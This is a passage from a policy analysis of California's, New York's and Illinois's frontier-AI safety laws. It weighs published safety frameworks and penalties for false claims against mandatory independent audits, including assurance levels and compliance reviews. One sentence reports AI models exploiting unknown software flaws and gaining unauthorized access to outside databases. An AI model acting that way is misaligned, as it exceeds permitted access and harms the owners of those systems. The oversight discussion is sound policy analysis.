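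Officials could in principle use these powers to carry out something close to an audit. California's attorney general, for example, could ask every large developer for the records behind its latest transparency report. But neither act requires officials to do this, and a subpoena mainly produces existing records and testimony. It is much less clear whether a subpoena could force a company to let state experts test a model with its safeguards off, which is often what it would take to disprove a claim about capabilities.

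### New York's new office

The new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office must collect developers' reports and, from 2028, produce its own yearly report on AI safety, including any changes to the law it recommends.

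Large frontier developers pay for all of this through fees that the department divides among them. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years or whenever the information changes materially. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the required contents:

- the company's legal and business names;
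- the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices;
- its major owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a subsidiary of a public one;
- three people whom officials can contact with questions about the act.

None of this concerns safety, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the office might be able to ask for more on the form.

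After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected. It can also collect unpaid fees. It cannot fine a company for a false claim in a system card or for ignoring its own framework, since only the attorney general can pursue those violations in court. As Davis Polk, a law firm, explains, the office and the attorney general each enforce certain provisions. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the office can "enforce the law", but this is true only of the registration and payment duties.

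The office may have more influence through its power to make rules, including rules that require more reporting or publication. The act's examples are requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office, to disclose information about the aftermath of critical incidents, and to disclose their plans and protocols for sharing information. SB 53 authorizes California's Office of Emergency Services to make rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards can substitute for the state's.

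So a New York rule could probably require the details about outside evaluations that California dropped from its July 2025 bill, such as how long the evaluators had access to the model. The office could also require dated summaries of each test that a developer promises in its framework, which would make false claims of compliance easier to spot.

Requiring an audit would be legally riskier. The rulemaking section does not mention audits, outside testing, inspections or access to models, and its examples all concern supplying information. Supporters of an audit rule could point out that the examples are not exhaustive. Opponents could cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down smoking rules because the health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. They could add that lawmakers apparently removed an audit clause from the RAISE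 Act.

The same uncertainty applies to other safeguards. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a system down, but the act gives the office no explicit power to require one.

### How a case over one false claim might go

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that, before releasing a model, it will finish testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. The company releases the model on March 1, 2027, and writes in its system card, "We completed every test our framework requires before release." It did not finish the biological-weapon tests until March 15. An evaluator reports this to the attorney general.

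The attorney general must first show that the law applies. Financial records would establish that the company passed the revenue threshold in 2026, and computing records would show whether the model passed the computing threshold. A company that had published a transparency report would find it hard to deny that it is a frontier developer, unless it had published the report voluntarily.

The attorney general can easily prove that the developer made the statement by producing an archived copy of the system card. The statement concerns compliance with the framework, so the attorney general does not have to show that the model could cause a catastrophe.

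To prove the statement false, she would need the version of the framework in force on March 1, the dated test logs and the record of the release decision. The company might argue that the framework required only the main tests before release and that the later ones were optional. It might claim that the March 1 release went to selected partners for evaluation, which does not count as deployment under either act. It might also produce an internal decision from February that removed the test deadline. Developers have 30 days after changing a framework to publish the new version, and neither act specifies which version applies in the meantime.

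The parties would next dispute whether the error was material. If the late tests found nothing alarming, the company would argue that the error made no difference. The attorney general's better answer is that the system card indicated that the results were known on March 1, when nobody yet knew what the tests would find.

The outcome could then depend on internal messages. If the head of testing warned the release team on February 27 that the tests were unfinished, the company would struggle to show good faith. If instead the employee who wrote the system card checked an internal dashboard that wrongly marked the tests as complete, the statement might qualify for the exception, which would defeat the false-statement claim. The company would still have broken its promise to finish the tests before release, so the attorney general could win under the duty to follow its own framework.

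If she proved both violations, California could collect at most $2 million. New York's limit would also be $2 million, or $4 million if the court treated one of them as a subsequent violation.

Delay could also defeat the case. Neither act sets a deadline for suing, but California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state, and New York allows three years for most statutory penalties. If the evaluator waited until 2031 to come forward, the company might still have to keep any text it had redacted from the system card. But the state would probably need to persuade a court that the time limit started only when officials learned of the falsehood.

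## The case that published plans and penalties are enough

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act argue that, for now, the best way to regulate frontier AI is to make developers publish a plan, follow it and pay a fine if they lie about it. They differ on what should come next. Trade groups such as TechNet oppose mandatory audits at least until auditors have common standards. Several think tanks, and one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, see disclosure as a first stage from which lawmakers will learn what further checks are needed.

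In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave the official case for the law, writing that it balances innovation with public safety and lets people have "greater confidence that frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed". He did not mention audits. Announcing the signing, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed two provisions under the heading of accountability: protection for whistleblowers and a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce. The official case therefore relies on insiders to reveal violations and on fines to deter them.

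### Why start with disclosure

The most common argument is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Auditing standards could also become outdated, since one written for chatbots might miss the main risks of a later model that works unsupervised for days. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, estimates that model capabilities double every four months (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). At that rate, if a standard took two years to write, capabilities would double six times in the meantime.

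Auditors would also lack agreed tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It compares the problem to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition four years after Congress passed it. The institute was criticizing a proposed federal framework, but a private auditor judging a model's danger would face the same difficulty.

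TechNet raised this objection to Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law that resembles California's and New York's but adds yearly third-party audits from 2028. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours audits, concedes that even the best current third-party assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on nonpublic information.

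The lack of standards is a weaker argument against audits that check only whether a developer followed its own framework. In defending the Illinois law, *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors there will check only this. They need no agreed measure of biological risk unless the framework makes a vague promise, such as "adequate" safeguards.

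Supporters also argue that developers know their systems best. The people who trained a model know how its filters work and where they have failed, while an official who lists required tests in advance may choose the wrong ones. This is a good reason to let companies design their own safeguards, but a weaker one to accept their word about the results. Their knowledge also has limits. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that developers themselves seem "unable to reliably predict or control the systems' behavior".

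Once a developer publishes its plans and results, many people can examine them. Researchers can compare a system card with the framework, and journalists can compare successive versions of the framework. Rivals know what test results are plausible and have a commercial reason to expose exaggeration. Critics could challenge OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, because the company had published the commitment they accused it of breaking. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison also fits the California and New York laws, except that public companies must have independent auditors check their financial statements.

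Publication also makes promises enforceable. Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) reported concerns that developers published safety information inconsistently and might stop if no law required it. Before 2026, a company that quietly dropped a promised test risked little more than criticism, but a large developer that does so now risks a penalty in California, even if it says nothing false. Bailey also credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

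The idea has spread to other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of an "emerging consensus" around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also includes the Illinois law in this consensus, so the trend is not evidence that lawmakers reject audits.

### The case against adding audits

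Opponents of audits say that audits cost too much. Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the Illinois law, like California's, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so such a start-up would not need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million is "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, which is a better argument for raising the threshold than for dropping audits. The Business Software Alliance's concern about trade secrets is more relevant to large developers, because an auditor with deep access could leak valuable information.

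Companies also want the same rules in every state. Kudon complained that Illinois had abandoned the idea of three states following one framework in the first year of such laws. Newsom similarly asked California's legislature to align SB 53 with any federal standards that were at least as protective, so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill when it already included audits, and OpenAI cited a national standard as one of its reasons. Two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits evidently found them acceptable as part of the bill.

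A more serious worry is that audits could give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a developer could pass an audit of an undemanding framework and advertise the result as proof that its model is safe. If the model later caused harm, the developer could cite the audit in court as evidence that it had taken care.

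Unaudited disclosures can also mislead. Like an audit that adds nothing, a reassuring report that nobody checks may be worse than none. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves of SB 53's limited scope but warns that its reports could become a "mere administrative formality". Companies must file summaries of internal risk every quarter even if nothing has changed. The foundation argues that these filings will be of little use unless state officials analyze them and share what they learn.

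### Collecting evidence before writing stricter rules

The most developed version of the disclosure-first view comes from the Carnegie Endowment. Less than three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer and Phillips-Robins described the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expanded on this in *Trust but Verify*. They write that lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks and safeguards while leaving companies free to change their methods.

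Suppose several developers report how they test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, and one test repeatedly gives early warning of dangerous abilities. Officials could check that finding, and legislators could then require the test. Had they acted two years earlier, they might have required a worse one. Brookings makes a similar case, describing disclosure as the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy.

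This approach only works if the evidence is reliable. If developers exaggerate how well a safeguard works and nobody checks, lawmakers could require a safeguard that fails. The Carnegie authors recognize this need. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and do not claim that it is sufficient as it stands. They write that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They note that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns, including models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

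Several contributors now work for organizations with a stake in how California carries out the law:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group, is at Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI.
- Michael Chen, another of the writers, is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' filings under SB 53.
- Conrad Stosz, also a writer, works at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and evaluates AI systems and could benefit from more demand for outside assessment.

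The report discloses these positions and states that Cuéllar, Ball and Chen did their work on it before they moved. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, is still at Carnegie. These interests also conflict with each other, so they give no simple reason to expect a bias for or against audits.

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's working group on frontier models. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Tech Brew that SB 53 was "really a first step" and that policymakers could add provisions as transparency produced more evidence. His organization later helped shape the amendments to the Illinois bill, including those specifying who could conduct audits and what the audits should cover. So at least one of SB 53's sponsors saw no conflict between starting with disclosure and requiring audits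 soon afterward.

### Why companies might reveal more than they must

A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework and reporting less about its models. Supporters of disclosure therefore need a reason to expect companies to reveal more than the law requires. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, each provide one. Both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie. In a process economists call unravelling, sellers with good news disclose it, so buyers treat silence as bad news, and in the end almost every seller discloses.

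Suppose three AI companies have tested what share of skilled attacks their safeguards stop. Company A's safeguards stop 90%, B's stop 60% and C's stop 30%. Buyers know the three scores but not which company has which, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer. The table shows the score buyers would expect from each company.

| Who discloses | A (true score 90) | B (true score 60) | C (true score 30) |
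|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A only | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| A and B | 90 | 60 | 30 |

If nobody discloses, buyers assume each company has the average score of 60. A gains by publishing its 90. Buyers then know the two silent companies have scores of 60 and 30, so they expect 45 from each. B now gains by publishing its 60, which leaves C as the only silent company. Buyers can work out that C's score is 30, so C gains nothing by hiding it.

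If this reasoning held for frontier AI, California's decision to require less detail about outside evaluations would matter less. A developer that gave evaluators six weeks with an unfiltered model would want to say so. If a developer wrote only "third parties took part", readers would suspect a much weaker evaluation. The state could then concentrate on punishing lies and rely on competition to get developers to disclose the details.

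Unravelling is often incomplete even when companies tell the truth. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Nearly all makers of low-fat dressings had labelled them voluntarily, but many makers of fattier dressings had not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required labels, which suggests that shoppers had not fully treated a missing label as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found a similar pattern in laboratory games. Players with poor results tended to withhold them, and many other players were not suspicious enough when results were withheld unless they received repeated feedback.

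Frontier AI presents two further problems. First, both state laws let developers redact details to protect public safety, so a missing result from a biological-weapon test could mean either that the developer was being responsibly cautious or that the model scored badly. Second, buyers may not reward the kind of safety these laws address, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought the model, and a customer might prefer a more useful model with weaker safeguards. Pressure to disclose would then have to come from investors, insurers, employees or officials.

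### What happens if companies can lie

Unravelling also requires that buyers can trust what companies disclose, either because they can check the claims themselves or because liars are caught and punished often enough to make lying unprofitable. If neither is true in the example, B and C can claim a score of 90 as easily as A can. Buyers realize this and ignore all three claims, so they again expect a score of 60 from each company. A earns nothing extra for its better safeguards and has less reason to keep paying for them.

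Economists call such statements, which are free to make and impossible to check, cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener share some interests. In this example it conveys nothing, because every company wants buyers to believe it has the highest score.

The false-statement rule is supposed to prevent this by making lies costly. Suppose each point of perceived safety is worth $1 million in sales. If buyers trusted the published scores, C would gain $60 million by claiming 90 instead of 30. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if:

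*chance of discovery × total loss if discovered > gain from the lie*

With a 50% chance of discovery, C would have to expect a loss of more than $120 million if caught. With a 10% chance, the figure rises to $600 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that when discovery is unlikely, the expected loss if caught must be very large. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a small fraction of either sum, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits under other laws or damage to the company's reputation.

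The state also needs the staff and expertise to investigate. Divya Sornaraja argues that a transparency right becomes a "paper-right" where the state lacks the institutions to enforce it (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Sornaraja on Transparency without Capacity*, 2026). Her paper is about European-style platform rules in emerging markets, which have far fewer resources than California or New York. But New York's attorney general was still hiring for her AI unit in November 2026, and few state lawyers have experience with tests for biological-weapon risk.

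ARI argues that without outside verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious" cases. It cites the California working group's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which the group based on the tobacco industry's success in misleading the public about smoking.

### How supporters answer

Supporters' best reply is that a lie can come to light without a scheduled audit. A false claim about a major test would usually require several people to stay quiet, including the testers and the managers who approved the release. Officials could learn the truth from whistleblowers, whom the California law protects, or from the incident reports it requires, and could then subpoena the company's records. Outsiders can test the released model's safeguards, and a claim about its capabilities may look implausible once a rival publishes results for a similar model. How often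 these channels work is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs for claims about public models and about internal use.

Supporters can add that a company caught lying could lose customers as well as pay a fine. If C's customers would cancel $2 billion in contracts on learning of the lie, a 4% chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of $80 million, more than the $60 million gain. This argument works only if customers care enough about catastrophic risk to leave and the company expects them to.

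The Carnegie paper instead proposes that the state build up its ability to verify claims as it learns more. California has begun to move in that direction with its law on independent verification organizations and its agency's recommendation of independent testing. Lawmakers could then aim new checks at the claims that disclosure leaves most doubtful. They would need to look for those claims deliberately, because an undetected lie gives them no evidence that stronger checks are needed.

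## The case for mandatory independent audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that developers have a conflict of interest and should not be the only ones checking their own safety claims. A developer with reassuring test results can release its model sooner and sell it more easily. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer also runs the tests, reports the results and decides whether anyone else may examine the evidence.

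*Frontier AI Auditing* compares developers' checks of their own safety claims to "grading their own homework" and describes two ways this can fail. Staff who built a system tend to share assumptions about it, so they can honestly miss a risk that an outsider would notice. Managers with a release date to meet may also press a safety team to test less or approve a model early. The paper cites tests by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. These tests are good evidence that outsiders catch honest mistakes, but weaker evidence about dishonest developers, because the companies had agreed to take part.

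Audits could also protect careful companies from careless rivals. In the earlier example of three companies, buyers ignored A's true score because C could claim the same one. A credible audit would let buyers tell A from C without waiting for a lie to be exposed.

### Lessons from tobacco and oil

California's working group on frontier models concluded in June 2025 that disclosure needs independent verification. Its main example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is the tobacco industry. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack.

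In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The settlement came 44 years after the companies began their campaign, which suggests that even large penalties for deception can come too late to replace verification.

The group's second example comes from the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group argues that third-party risk assessment could have given policymakers better evidence in time to act on it.

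Audits might not have changed the outcome in either example. Independent scientists had reached similar conclusions about smoking and warming, and the companies still delayed action. But outsiders know less about frontier AI than they did about tobacco. Researchers could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. The argument for guaranteed access is therefore stronger for AI than for the group's examples. The group also said it was not attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers.

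The group's recommendations went beyond compliance audits. Much of its discussion of third-party assessment concerns independent researchers, who can bring more people and more varied backgrounds to testing models than a company's own staff can. The group wanted legal protection for these researchers because developers' terms of service often forbid such testing. It endorsed no particular bill, so its report supports independent checking in general more clearly than it supports the audit clause that legislators added to SB 53 a month later.

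### What officials would miss

ARI applied the working group's conclusion to SB 53 in November 2025, in a paper opposing the law as a model for federal legislation.

The group predicted that officials would catch only egregious violations. They could miss a smaller one if, for example, a developer promised twelve tests and ran eleven. The released model would behave exactly as it would have if the company had run the twelfth, and the few employees who knew might think the omission too minor to risk their jobs over. The attorney general would then have no reason to investigate. If the developer ran none of the tests, many more people would know. An auditor who compared the promised list with the test log would find either violation.

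ARI made this forecast before SB 53's main duties took effect, so it isn't evidence of how California enforces the law. The group also quoted Governor Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed proposal for how audits should work. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work if audits became compulsory. The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk:

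- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development;
- harmful behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended;
- theft of, or tampering with, models and sensitive data;
- harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

California's and New York's laws only partly cover the first two and do not cover the last, so an audit of compliance with either law would be narrower than the one the paper proposes.

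The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can give a false picture of the developer's overall risk. The public model may be well protected while staff use a version with fewer safeguards. The developer may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that behaves safely in a chat may cause harm once it can take many actions in sequence. A company may also guard its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without filters.

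Auditors would study the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that heavy unexplained use could point to a model the company has not disclosed.

Much of this information is confidential, and some would be dangerous to publish. The paper suggests that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers sometimes do when one company is considering buying another. It also proposes preventing developers from watching the auditors' tests, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

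### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in how much confidence they justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the differences clear. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, verify more for themselves, and allow for the possibility that the company is deceiving them.

| Level | Length and access | What it can establish | What it cannot rule out | Rough cost |
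|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards or paperwork | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; partial access to models' inner workings, release records, test logs and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
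| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

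The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 it predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and the paper gave early and late 2027, respectively, as guesses for when they might be ready.

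In the earlier example, a developer falsely claimed to have finished its biological-weapon tests before release. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and could easily miss this. An AAL-2 auditor reads release checklists and decision records, and would probably notice if they examined the records for that release. If managers had forged the dates in the log, it might take an AAL-3 audit to find out.

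Audits at the two lower levels are therefore better at catching careless developers than dishonest ones. But even a modest audit makes lying harder, because the company must deceive both the public and a trained auditor who reads its records, and it may need more employees to help.

The cost estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain, weaken the objection that audits are too expensive. A $1 million audit would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Staff time would add to the cost, and audits at the highest levels would cost several times as much.

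### Checking a company against its own framework

A compliance audit can be much narrower than the examination that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest three versions of a review in which an outsider checks only whether a company follows its own framework. They write mainly about voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and the technology company G42 had already promised to commission.

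| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal reports, approval emails and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, system logs and tests of the models |
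| Method | Judge the framework as written | Turn its main promises into a short checklist | Turn its promises into a full set of specific checks |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key parties | A public summary, with private details for key parties |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
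| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The proposals pair reviewers because few people have all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but have less experience of compliance work.

Suppose a company promises that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release. That promise is too general for a reviewer to test easily. The company could first break it into specific duties: two named employees monitor the safety case, staff review possible threats every quarter, and the team meets after each release. The reviewer then checks a random sample of these duties and reports any that the company neglected.

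Homewood and colleagues expect employees to follow a framework more closely when they know a review is coming. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, but they may stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a successful release.

Reviews also create security risks, a concern the Business Software Alliance raised about SB 53's audit clause. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access banking data held by Capital One. Tracking which files reviewers open and dividing sensitive material among them would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

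The minimalist version would probably miss the late biological-weapon test, because organization charts and board minutes rarely record when a test finished. Even if the reviewer found it, the public would learn only that a review had taken place. A law that required an "independent audit" without specifying what the auditor can see or what must be published could therefore achieve very little.

### Illinois enacts the requirement

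Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification.

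Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main section. That section requires developers to follow a framework, publish transparency reports and send summaries of internal risk to the state. It also contains Illinois's version of the false-statement rule, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer has made materially false statements about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the new requirement as one for audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models".

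A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later. The 2028 start is two years earlier than the one in the audit requirement that California deleted from SB 53. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after the requirement takes effect.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends further safeguards, such as a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers, and a cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Illinois requires neither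 of these, but auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. Experiments in other industries have tested whether auditors report honestly on the companies that pay them.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of anything it published with redactions. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test a model with its filters off might have to argue that the test was necessary to check a particular claim.

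The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The act doesn't define that term, so auditors could judge the same lapse differently. If a company finished a test two weeks late, one auditor might treat it as a minor lapse, while another might call it a material deviation because the company released the model without knowing the result. The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules, and describe the auditor's methods and evidence. The lead auditor signs the report.

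Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It may not redact a finding because it is embarrassing, but officials may struggle to tell why a passage is missing. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply. In California, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the full text, while the audit clause deleted from SB 53 would have given the public no individual audit results.

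**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue. If a developer fails to have an audit, the penalty can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million for any later violation. The same limits apply if it lies or ignores its framework. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so most of the pressure to comply will have to come from the higher limit for later violations, penalties for additional violations such as failing to publish a report, or the risk to the company's reputation. The act has no penalty for a negligent or dishonest auditor, whereas the clause deleted from SB 53 included one of only up to $10,000.

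Under the Illinois act, the state can also let a company comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the state requires. This prevents developers from substituting weaker federal rules, though Congress could still override the state law.

### Who supported and opposed the Illinois law

Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill. They may be able to afford audits more easily than a rival that has just crossed the revenue threshold. Governor Pritzker presented the act as a response to federal inaction. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

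Opponents had objected to the cost and to the lack of auditing standards. The lack of standards matters more for some parts of the audit than for others. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company published a report or ran a promised test. Deciding whether a claim about catastrophic risk is materially false may require judging how dangerous the model is. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet exist for frontier AI.

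The Illinois audits could help officials elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, and California's later laws on auditors do not oblige developers to hire one. But the three states regulate largely the same companies, which will probably use one framework for all three. If an Illinois auditor reports in 2028 that a developer skipped a promised test, the attorneys general of California and New York can use the published report as evidence to begin their own investigations, though the verification gap in their states' laws would remain.

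### Full compliance with a weak plan

An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can certify full compliance with a plan that does little for safety. Suppose developer A promises twelve demanding tests and completes eleven, while developer B promises one internal questionnaire and completes it. The auditor reports a deviation by A and none by B, although A has learned far more about its model. Anyone who compared only the audit results would wrongly trust B more than A. A might also promise less the following year to avoid another reported deviation.

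ARI argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a developer from announcing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Illinois's act lists the same ten topics as SB 53 and likewise requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Auditors under the Illinois act recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but they are not required to assess whether the framework is good enough. They also do not have to identify promises too vague to assess, which a clause deleted from SB 53 would have required.

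Supporters of audits can reply that a weak plan is a different problem from a false claim and is easier to spot. Developers must publish their frameworks, so researchers, journalists and legislators can read B's plan and criticize it without an auditor's help, but they cannot see whether A ran its twelfth test. Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and its implementation are enough to control the risks. An audit that checks only compliance is still useful, provided nobody presents it as proof of safety.

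This reply is a convincing defence of compliance audits, but public criticism may not be enough to make B improve its plan. None of the three states' laws sets a minimum standard that would let an attorney general penalize a developer for promising too little. ARI therefore wants both a requirement for third-party audits and federal agencies with the power to set standards. It praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards and banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, provisions that New York has since dropped. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise says that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, and that companies need strong incentives to meet them.

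Under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, a weak plan could have failed an audit, but auditors would have had to decide for themselves how much testing was enough. Illinois's act instead has auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework, which they can judge more reliably. Without new legislation, the requirements can become stricter only if a developer chooses to commit in its framework to a specific outside standard, which the auditor must then check that it met.

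## The case for licensed verifiers or government inspectors

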